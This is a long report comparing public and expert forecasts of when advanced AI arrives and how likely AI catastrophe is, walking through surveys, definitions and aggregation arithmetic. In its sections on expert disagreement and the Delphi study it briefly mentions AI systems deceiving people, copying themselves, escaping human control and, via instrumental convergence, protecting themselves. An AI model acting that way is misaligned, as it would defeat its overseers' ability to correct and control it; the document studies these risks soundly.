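# When AI catastrophe could occur: what the public expects and what experts expect

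## What the surveys ask, whom they ask and how to read the answers

Since the 2010s, researchers and polling companies have asked how soon artificial intelligence will match human abilities and how likely it is to cause a disaster that kills a large part of humanity. They have surveyed the public, scientists who develop AI, and forecasters with a record of good predictions. The answers matter for policy because a government that expects danger within ten years has reason to act differently from one that expects it in a hundred.

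Some readers of these surveys conclude that the public expects danger sooner than experts do, and some conclude the opposite. Others think the answers depend mostly on the question's wording.

### Three questions in one headline

A headline like "Experts fear AI catastrophe by 2050" combines three questions: when very capable AI will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and when that catastrophe would happen. The answer to the first doesn't determine the answer to the third. Someone may expect machines to outperform people at everything by 2040 but be harmless. Someone else may expect a terrorist group to cause a catastrophe with cruder systems well before then. Researchers have collected far more answers about when capable AI will arrive than about when a catastrophe would happen, and much confusion comes from treating arrival dates as catastrophe dates.

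### What counts as the event

The most common milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks that require being human, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. An HLMI date is therefore when somebody could build such machines, and hospitals and building firms might take decades more to install them.

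A 2018 survey of the American public used the same label for a milestone that is easier to reach. *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter that reports the results, defines it as machines outperforming the median person at nearly all the tasks that matter to today's economy. This definition does not require machines to be cheaper, so someone with the same beliefs about AI should give it an earlier date.

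Grace and colleagues also asked a separate group of researchers about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, this should happen at about the same time as HLMI. But unlike the HLMI group, these respondents first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

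Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition leaves out mainly physical occupations such as plumbing and nursing. The institute's question asks for the chance that more than half of an expert panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, so the answer is a forecast of expert opinion as well as of technology. Some forecasters instead use the term transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did.

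The surveys ask about different harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as an AI catastrophe if AI causes it and over 10% of the world's population dies within five years. It also asks about a far smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Grace and colleagues asked about a graver outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which this report calls extinction-level. An event can meet either of the two larger definitions without meeting the other. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would be an AI catastrophe but not extinction-level, while permanent control by machines would be only extinction-level if everyone survived.

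Suppose a teacher named Karin answers all of these questions in 2026. She thinks AI will probably do desk work as well as skilled people by 2035, and that machines will probably beat people at every task, including roofing, by 2055. She gives an 80% chance that an AI accident or attack will kill 50 people by 2050, a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and a 2% chance of an extinction-level outcome by 2100. Her answers are consistent, but two reporters could truthfully describe them in very different ways. One could write that she expects AI to catch up with people in nine years and thinks an AI disaster very likely. The other could write that she expects it to take 29 years and thinks disaster very unlikely.

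Many questions are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of catastrophe twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. Karin might answer 2% for slow progress and 12% for rapid progress. If she thinks slow progress has a 60% chance and rapid progress 40%, her overall estimate is 6% (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12%), so quoting only the 12% would double it.

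### How people give their answers

Commercial pollsters mostly use word scales. Ipsos has asked people how real they feel the threat is of an AI-based defence system breaking free of human control, with answers such as "a very real threat"; the wording appears in *Public opinion, late 2025*, a page on the prediction-market site Manifold. Word scales are quick to use and require no arithmetic. But if a question has no deadline, an answer of "likely" doesn't show when respondents expect the event, and two people who choose the same word may have quite different probabilities in mind. Grace and colleagues reduced the second problem in some questions by attaching numbers to the words, so that "unlikely" meant 10–40%.

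Word scales also hide a respondent's fear of outcomes that seem possible but not most likely. The 2018 American survey asked people to pick one overall outcome of HLMI, on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. AI researchers answering a similar question divided 100% among the possible outcomes. If a hundred people each saw a 10% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of a good result, none of them would pick extinction as the single outcome, but their average probability of extinction would be 10%. The share of people who choose an outcome is therefore a different quantity from the average probability they give it, even though both are percentages.

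Surveys collect numerical answers as percentages or as odds. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million has to type 0.0001 into a percentage box but can write "1 in 1,000,000" when answering in odds. Experiments show that this kind of change in wording shifts answers.

The most useful question formats for timing measure cumulative probability, the chance that an event has happened by a given year. In a fixed-year question, respondents are given the year and estimate the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe this way, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. If Karin answers 2% by 2050 and 6% by 2100, she places a third of this century's risk before 2050. Readers can only guess what she believes about the years between those dates and after 2100.

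In a fixed-probability question, respondents instead give the year in which they think the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. This format suits milestones that most people expect eventually, but it works badly for catastrophes. Karin's estimate of 6% never reaches 50% this century, so she could only write "never". Some of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues did write "never" or "infinity" for technical milestones, and the team entered these answers as 100,000,000 years. For HLMI, the team gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and the other half fixed years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead), then combined the two sets of answers with equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate.

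The last common form is a question about whether something will happen, followed by a question about the date. Where the first part is a plain yes or no, only those who say yes go on to name a year, and the typical year describes believers alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's version for AGI is more informative: a probability that it happens before 2100, then a range of years on the supposition that it does. To turn such a pair into a cumulative probability, one multiplies:

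chance by year *t* = chance that it happens at all × chance that it comes by *t*, if it happens

Suppose Karin gives catastrophe a 6% chance of happening this century, and a 50% chance of happening by 2060 if it happens this century. Multiplying the two gives a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2060. A reporter who looked only at her second answer would wrongly write that she expects catastrophe in 2060. Multiplying is exact for one person's answers but gives only a rough estimate for a group's medians, because the person with the median answer to the first question may not have the median answer to the second.

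### From many answers to one number

If five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 20%, higher than four of the five answers. Raising the highest answer from 82% to 97% would lift the mean to 23% but leave the median at 5%. Both are legitimate summaries, but comparing one group's median with another group's mean can show a gap even when the two groups gave the same answers. Headlines also use the share of people whose answers reach some threshold. In this example, 40% of people put the chance at 10% or more, which does not mean that the risk is 40%.

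Dates take more work. Each respondent in the survey by Grace and colleagues supplied three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, using the cumulative form of the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100% at a pace that two adjustable numbers control. They then averaged the curves, year by year:

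F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person *i* gives to the event within *t* years, and *n* is the number of people. The group's "50% year" is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. It can differ from the median person's own 50% year because confident early answers have a large effect on the average. For example, if three people reach 50% after 8, 25 and 60 years, their curves might stand at 95%, 40% and 15% after 20 years. Those figures average 50%, so the group's 50% year is 20 years away, five years sooner than the median person's.

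The gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so a person who thinks the event may never happen is averaged in as expecting it very late. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that filling in unasked years this way generally rules out sudden jumps. The 2018 American survey used the same procedure so that its results could be compared with those of AI researchers, but without the weights that would make its sample match the population.

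The group's answer can have a wide spread because each person is unsure or because confident people disagree. Murphy and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity, in which the total variance equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means.

### Who answers

Three projects supply most of the expert evidence. Grace and colleagues run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) series. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the source of the AGI and catastrophe definitions above. Evidence on public opinion comes from the public samples attached to XPT and LEAP, the 2018 American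 survey, a 2024 survey of the Swedish public, and commercial polls.

| Survey | Year | Who answered | Recruitment | Main form of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 2023, after rounds in 2016 and 2022 | 2,778 AI researchers | E-mails to authors at six leading AI venues | Fixed-year or fixed-probability for milestones; percentages for outcomes |
| XPT | 2022 | 169 forecasters; 912 college graduates in a parallel survey | Forecasters applied; graduates came largely from the UK and US | Probabilities by set years |
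| LEAP | Since 2025 | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public | Invitations to prominent experts; public from earlier studies | Probabilities, ranges and dates |
| US public survey | 2018 | 2,000 Americans | Online polling platform | Fixed-year for HLMI; word scale for its effects |
| Commercial polls | Various | Members of the public | Differs by company | Mostly word scales |

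For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and offered $50. About 15% responded. The team looked for differences between respondents and non-respondents and found no large ones, though such checks cannot rule them out. Most respondents saw only some of the questions, so many results are based on answers from several hundred people. The respondents are experts in AI but are not known to be skilled at forecasting.

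Superforecasters earned the name through accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or two, and few of them work on AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute. Only some of the experts specialised in AI; others came from fields such as nuclear weapons and biology. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Those figures are from the full report, as quoted in comments under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half of the experts dropped out. Those who stayed spent months writing out their reasons and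 trying to persuade one another. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

LEAP surveys a wider range of experts. Murphy and colleagues invited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and they pay for accurate answers to questions that resolve soon enough to score. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those on the original invitation list. The team therefore gave their answers less weight, which did not change the main results. The figure of 339 includes every expert who completed at least one of the first three surveys. Single rounds had fewer respondents, such as 277 in the second, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

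LEAP's public sample calls for the most caution. It consists largely of people who had already stayed with demanding, weeks-long studies for the same institute, supplemented with older Republicans and people whose education ended with high school. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. Weighting can correct a shortage of older Republicans, but it cannot supply the views of people who would never spend half an hour on a forecasting survey, as the median member of this sample did each time.

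## What experts and trained forecasters expect, and where they disagree

Comparing the public with experts requires choosing which experts to use. In surveys from 2026, the median probability given for a civilisation-scale disaster this century ranges from 2% to 25%, depending on who answered, what counted as a disaster and how fast respondents assumed AI would improve. The median dates for AGI are 17 years apart.

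### When capable AI might arrive

The broadest recent evidence comes from LEAP, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If AGI does arrive, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

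These medians, combined with the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between those dates, it passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

People who work on AI's dangers expect AGI far sooner. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. Their median was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Even the latest answer, 2045, was earlier than the median LEAP expert's date.

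The two groups were forecasting different kinds of AI. The summit's definition required AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, but it counted as soon as someone could build it. LEAP's definition leaves out manual work but requires a product that is already on sale. Several summit respondents wrote that including physical work made their dates later, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. Each definition is stricter than the other in some respect, so it is hard to say how much of the gap they explain.

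The largest survey of AI researchers, by Grace and colleagues, is now three years old. In October 2023, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A separate random group of respondents was asked about full automation of labour, which is nearly the same event, and did not give it a 50% chance until 2116. A journalist could therefore quote either 2047 or 2116 as the date by which AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything.

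The 2023 figures appear to be the latest published, although a newer round of the survey exists. In July 2025, Grace told a forum user who had asked for recent surveys (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*) that the 2024 results "should be out soon". AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, had listed no such results on its blog by January 2026.

Superforecasters in 2022 expected advanced AI later than superforecasters do now. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts their even-odds date for advanced AI at 2060. They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about the dangers of AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. After the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI systems able to substitute fully for human labour. LEAP asked a different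 panel different questions, so comparing these answers with its 2047 date shows only roughly how much superforecasters' views have changed.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how soon after HLMI AI would be vastly better than people in all professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Someone with those views who expects HLMI in 2047 might not expect AI to reach that level until the 2070s.

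### How likely a catastrophe is, and by when

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists about AI catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the experts' median answers with those from the 2022 tournament, which used a similar threshold of about 800 million deaths.

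| Median expert's probability of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, slow progress (2026) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP, rapid progress (2026) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT, no scenario (2022) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The LEAP experts' risk estimates are five times as high for 2050 and 2100 if progress is rapid, and about twelve times as high for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, as some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into action first.

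The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. With rapid AI progress, the median estimate for 2100 was 15%, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

An overall estimate depends on how likely each of the two scenarios is. In the panel's first results, which the institute announced in *Introducing LEAP*, experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, leaving about half for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, these probabilities imply an overall chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 of about 4% to 8%.

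Even that range is unreliable, because the experts were predicting what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute reworded its report after critics pointed this out.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament saw much less danger than the experts did. Their median estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, against the experts' 12%. The gap was proportionally wider for human extinction, where Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI specialists, and 4.75% for 15 specialists in existential risk generally. But the AI specialists were a small group, and the 95% confidence interval around their median was 0.49% to 10%, which slightly overlaps the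 superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%.

AI researchers outside the tournament gave estimates similar to those of the tournament's specialists. The main ESPAI question in 2023 asked about an extinction-level outcome with no deadline, and the median answer was 5%. Grace and colleagues gave other respondents a version limited to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%, which suggests that most researchers who worry about such an outcome place it within a century. The mean for the main question was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Still, 68% of the researchers considered good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones.

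At the summit, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 people put the chance at 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, though the median is often read as a forecast about it, and one respondent attributed most of the danger to events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The estimate also includes outcomes without mass death. Another respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be a bad future.

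### A much lower bar for catastrophe

The highest figures for the next few years come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The panel included university researchers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

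Saeri and colleagues divided AI risk into 24 types, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons, and experts judged the types they knew about. For each type, they assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to late 2030. Assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 types. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, that average fell to 12%, but no type's average fell below 5%.

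These percentages are far higher than the 1% that LEAP's experts gave for 2030, even with rapid progress. Much of the difference comes from the threshold. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. They note that the 2022 tournament's threshold was 800 million deaths. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the tournament.

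The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar financial threshold in its question about a smaller disaster, one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. If it does happen, both groups gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

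That 16% is close to the Delphi figures. The Delphi panel still seems more pessimistic, because LEAP's threshold is only 50 deaths from any use of AI, while each Delphi figure covers a single type of risk. But the Delphi figures are means, not medians, and include intangible harms that LEAP's question leaves out.

The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 18 risks would lead to catastrophe by 2030. It would be 85% if each risk had an independent 10% chance, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks probably go together, so the separate estimates do not add up to near-certain disaster. For example, a race between companies might produce a system with dangerous capabilities, which criminals then use for a cyberattack, and that single disaster could count under three of the risks.

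### Reading a date from cumulative probabilities

None of these surveys asked experts to name the year of a catastrophe, but their cumulative probabilities contain information about timing.

The tournament experts' medians were 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. On these figures, humanity has a 99.65% chance of getting through 2030 without an AI catastrophe and a 95% chance of getting through 2050. Suppose that in each year between those dates there is the same risk, *h*, of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. Then:

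0.9965 × (1 − h)²⁰ = 0.95

Solving this gives a yearly risk of about 0.24%. For the following fifty years, the equation is:

0.95 × (1 − h)⁵⁰ = 0.88

The yearly risk is now about 0.15%. The same method gives about 0.04% a year between the tournament and 2030. So the yearly risk is highest between 2030 and 2050, although the cumulative probability keeps rising to 2100.

Half of the century's 12% risk accumulates by about 2057. In LEAP's figures, half accumulates by 2050 in both scenarios (1% of 2% in one, and 5% of 10% in the other). If AI does kill a tenth of humanity this century, the typical figures therefore make it about as likely to happen before the end of 2050 as after. But the typical expert thinks it probably won't happen at all.

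Treating medians as one person's forecasts can be misleading. Suppose three experts, Ana, Ben and Chloe, produced the tournament's figures.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 8% | 9% |
| Ben | 0.35% | 1% | 12% |
| Chloe | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| Median | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The medians match the real ones, so they imply that yearly risk falls after 2050, but only Ana expects that. Ben's estimate of yearly risk rises from about 0.03% to 0.24%, and Chloe's from about 0.16% to 0.92%. The median for 2050 is Chloe's answer and the other two medians are Ben's, so the curve through them matches none of the three forecasts. The calculation fairly summarizes the published figures, but it can't establish that most experts expect the danger to peak before 2050.

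### Why informed people disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from who is in each sample. People who think AGI is distant or harmless seldom work on preventing an AI disaster, so they rarely attend summits about it. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, given them memos arguing for it, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The organisers conceded that the guests leaned towards one outlook but thought many had formed their opinions well before reading the memos.

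A survey at Harvard shows how large the effect of selection might be. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked people who had chosen to attend an event on AI risk a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The researchers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and AI had improved for more than two years since the ESPAI survey. These differences may explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold one.

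Differences in who took part may also explain why the tournament's experts gave AI catastrophe a 12% chance in 2022, higher than LEAP's experts gave it in 2026 even in a scenario of rapid AI progress. People connected to effective altruism made up a larger share of the tournament's experts than of LEAP's, and the LEAP team gives their answers less weight.

People also disagree widely within each sample. In the tournament, the middle 90% of answers on the risk of extinction from AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A better-balanced sample would produce a more representative median, but experts would still disagree.

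Experts may also disagree because many of them have never studied the arguments for danger. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop its own drives, including self-preservation.

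Those who saw AI as a tool knew less about safety research. Field found that about 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will have reason to protect itself and gain resources, since both help it reach the goal. Among respondents who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

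Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. Grace and colleagues similarly found that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave higher risk estimates. But the cause could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The link is also weak, as familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

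The sample makes the link between knowledge and concern harder to interpret. Only about one in ten people whom Field invited replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme on AI risk. They knew the terms and were also by far the most worried. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A handful of safety researchers could therefore account for much of the link.

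Field also had some participants read a short warning about AI or other technologies, such as a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, while others read an ordinary news article. Opinions barely changed whichever text people read. This suggests that ignorance of the arguments isn't the main obstacle, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters exchanged millions of words over four months and still ended far apart on AI. Each group had heard the other's case at length, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the remaining disagreement. Both groups still considered AI a priority for extra resources, so the superforecasters weren't dismissing the subject. However, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who left might have ended up closer to the other side.

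The organisers later tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI, and published the outcome in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, and neither side moved much towards the other.

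The two groups came much closer to agreeing when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a major fall in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. These estimates are rough, because there were so few participants and the horizon is so distant. But they suggest that many sceptics think AI could eventually go very badly, and mainly doubt that it will happen this century.

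## The case that the public expects danger sooner than experts do

In 2018, the typical American thought there was a better-than-even chance that machines would outperform people at most work within ten years. AI researchers had recently estimated that it would take more than forty years for the chance to reach even odds. In later surveys, members of the public were also more likely than experts to predict that AI would escape human control or seriously harm people. The argument that the public expects danger sooner combines the public's earlier dates for capable AI with its more pessimistic view of what AI will do.

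### Earlier dates for capable AI

The early dates come from Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence* gives results for the whole sample and for the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering.

| Chance of HLMI by | Lowest quarter gave at most | Median | Highest quarter gave at least | Median, computing or engineering degree |
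|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 70% | 50% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 88% | 70% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 97% | 73% |

A few enthusiasts could not have produced these figures. About three-quarters of the sample gave HLMI at least a 50% chance by 2038.

Zhang and Dafoe then combined the answers using the method that Grace and colleagues had used for AI researchers in 2016. The public's averaged curve reached a 50% probability in 2026, while the researchers' reached it in 2061. Müller and Bostrom's expert survey, published in 2014, put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050, at least 14 years later than the public's.

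The researchers were given a stricter definition of HLMI, so they were predicting when a harder milestone would be reached. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained a gap as large as 35 years. They also pointed to their July 2017 pilot survey, which asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, about AI with the intelligence of an average human. The median answers were a 44% chance by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067, so this group also expected it much sooner than the researchers did.

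The pilot is good evidence that the early dates don't depend on one sample or one wording. But Zhang and Dafoe present it as a test of the researchers' definition, and the wording they print is much easier to satisfy. An AI as capable as an average person might still be worse than a good surgeon or plumber. Respondents in both surveys were therefore dating a different milestone from the researchers.

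The size of the gap is also weaker evidence than it seemed in 2018. In 2023, AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for HLMI and the full automation of labour, which are nearly identical. If wording can change experts' forecasts that much, it could plausibly account for the 35-year gap between experts and the public.

Respondents with computing or engineering degrees gave almost the same answers as everyone else for 2028 and 2038. They were noticeably more doubtful about 2068, but their dates were still far closer to the public's than to the researchers'. General technical training therefore seems to make little difference to the early dates, which is evidence against another explanation for them, that most people know little about computers. Few people with engineering degrees work on AI, however, so a career in AI research might still make more difference.

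Zhang and Dafoe also cite a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that included experts and non-experts. The median AI expert gave HLMI an even chance by 2061, and the median non-expert by 2039. Because both groups took part in the same study, differing definitions are less likely to explain the 22-year gap. However, Walsh's non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, and people who choose to read about AI may expect more from it than others do.

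People who expect capable AI sooner also expect danger sooner only if they think capable AI will be dangerous. Suppose that Marta, a shop manager, expects HLMI in 2026, and Henrik, an AI researcher, expects it in 2061. If both believe that HLMI would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade of its arrival, Marta places that danger between 2026 and 2036, and Henrik places it between 2061 and 2071. But if Marta thinks HLMI will be safe, her early date doesn't imply that she expects early danger. The case therefore also requires evidence that the public expects capable AI to be dangerous.

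### Expectations of harm

Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents to suppose that HLMI could exist one day, and to choose the description that best fit its long-run effect on humanity. Thirty-four per cent expected it to be harmful and slightly over a quarter expected it to be good, while 18% said they didn't know. The 34% includes the 12% of respondents who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction.

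In 2016, AI researchers had given "extremely bad" an average probability of 9%. The public's 12% is the share of people who chose "extremely bad", so it doesn't show that the public was more worried than the researchers. The public's average probability could have been higher or lower than 9%. Suppose that everyone who chose "extremely bad" thought it 40% likely. The public's average would be about 5% if everyone else thought it impossible, and about 14% if everyone else gave it a 10% chance.

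Zhang and Dafoe made a fairer comparison by putting both groups on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good). They gave each member of the public the score of the outcome that person had chosen. For each researcher, they multiplied each outcome's score by the probability the researcher gave it, then added up the results. The public averaged −0.17 and the researchers 0.08, so the public was gloomier, but only by a quarter of a point on a scale four points wide. The scale also measures fear of catastrophe poorly, because it scores possible extinction as only twice as bad as an outcome that is bad on balance.

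The German study *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) has the advantage of covering a fixed period. It gave 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen". The team converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, where zero is the midpoint. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), appeared in *AI & Society*.

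| Within ten years, AI… | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| considers humans a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −5.9 | +17.6 |
| determines warfare | +39.8 | +23.8 |
| is misused by criminals | +90.5 | +67.7 |
| Average of all 71 statements | +25.2 | +12.7 |

These scores come from ratings on a scale from one to six and are not probabilities. On that original scale, the experts' average for the destruction of humanity was about 1.6 and the public's was 3.0. The experts' average was therefore close to "will not happen", while the public's leaned only slightly that way. On loss of control, the two groups' averages fell on opposite sides of the midpoint.

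Experts rated most of the 71 statements as more likely than the public did, including several dangerous ones. They thought it more likely that criminals would misuse AI and that AI would determine how wars are fought. The public gave higher ratings than experts mainly to scenarios in which AI itself becomes a powerful and perhaps hostile actor. Someone who expects a terrorist to cause a catastrophe using AI could read these ratings as evidence that experts are more worried than the public.

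Part of the difference may come from how people use rating scales. Brauner and colleagues found that the public's average ratings were closer together than the experts'. If members of the public give middling ratings to anything they are unsure about, they will seem more worried than experts about whatever experts consider nearly impossible. That could explain much of the gap on the destruction of humanity, but it is a poor explanation for the gap on loss of control. Experts rated AI running companies (−25.0) about as unlikely as AI being a family member (−26.2). The public also rated both as unlikely, but considered AI running companies much more likely (−7.1) than AI being a family member (−43.0).

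The expert ratings are also less precise than they appear in the table. With 119 experts rating 15 statements each, only about 25 experts would have rated each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public. The team found the experts through its own contacts, recent publications and referrals, and 77 of them lived in Germany. Half had worked on AI for five years or less. A different group of 25 could have given a somewhat different average, although a gap of 56 points on the destruction of humanity is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

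American surveys show the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* (2025) compares a survey of US adults with a survey of AI experts. Thirty-five per cent of the public thought AI was likely to cause major harm to humans over that period, compared with 20% of the experts. Only 18% of the public thought such harm was unlikely, compared with 46% of the experts, which is a wider gap. Among those who took a side, about two-thirds of the public expected major harm, compared with three in ten experts.

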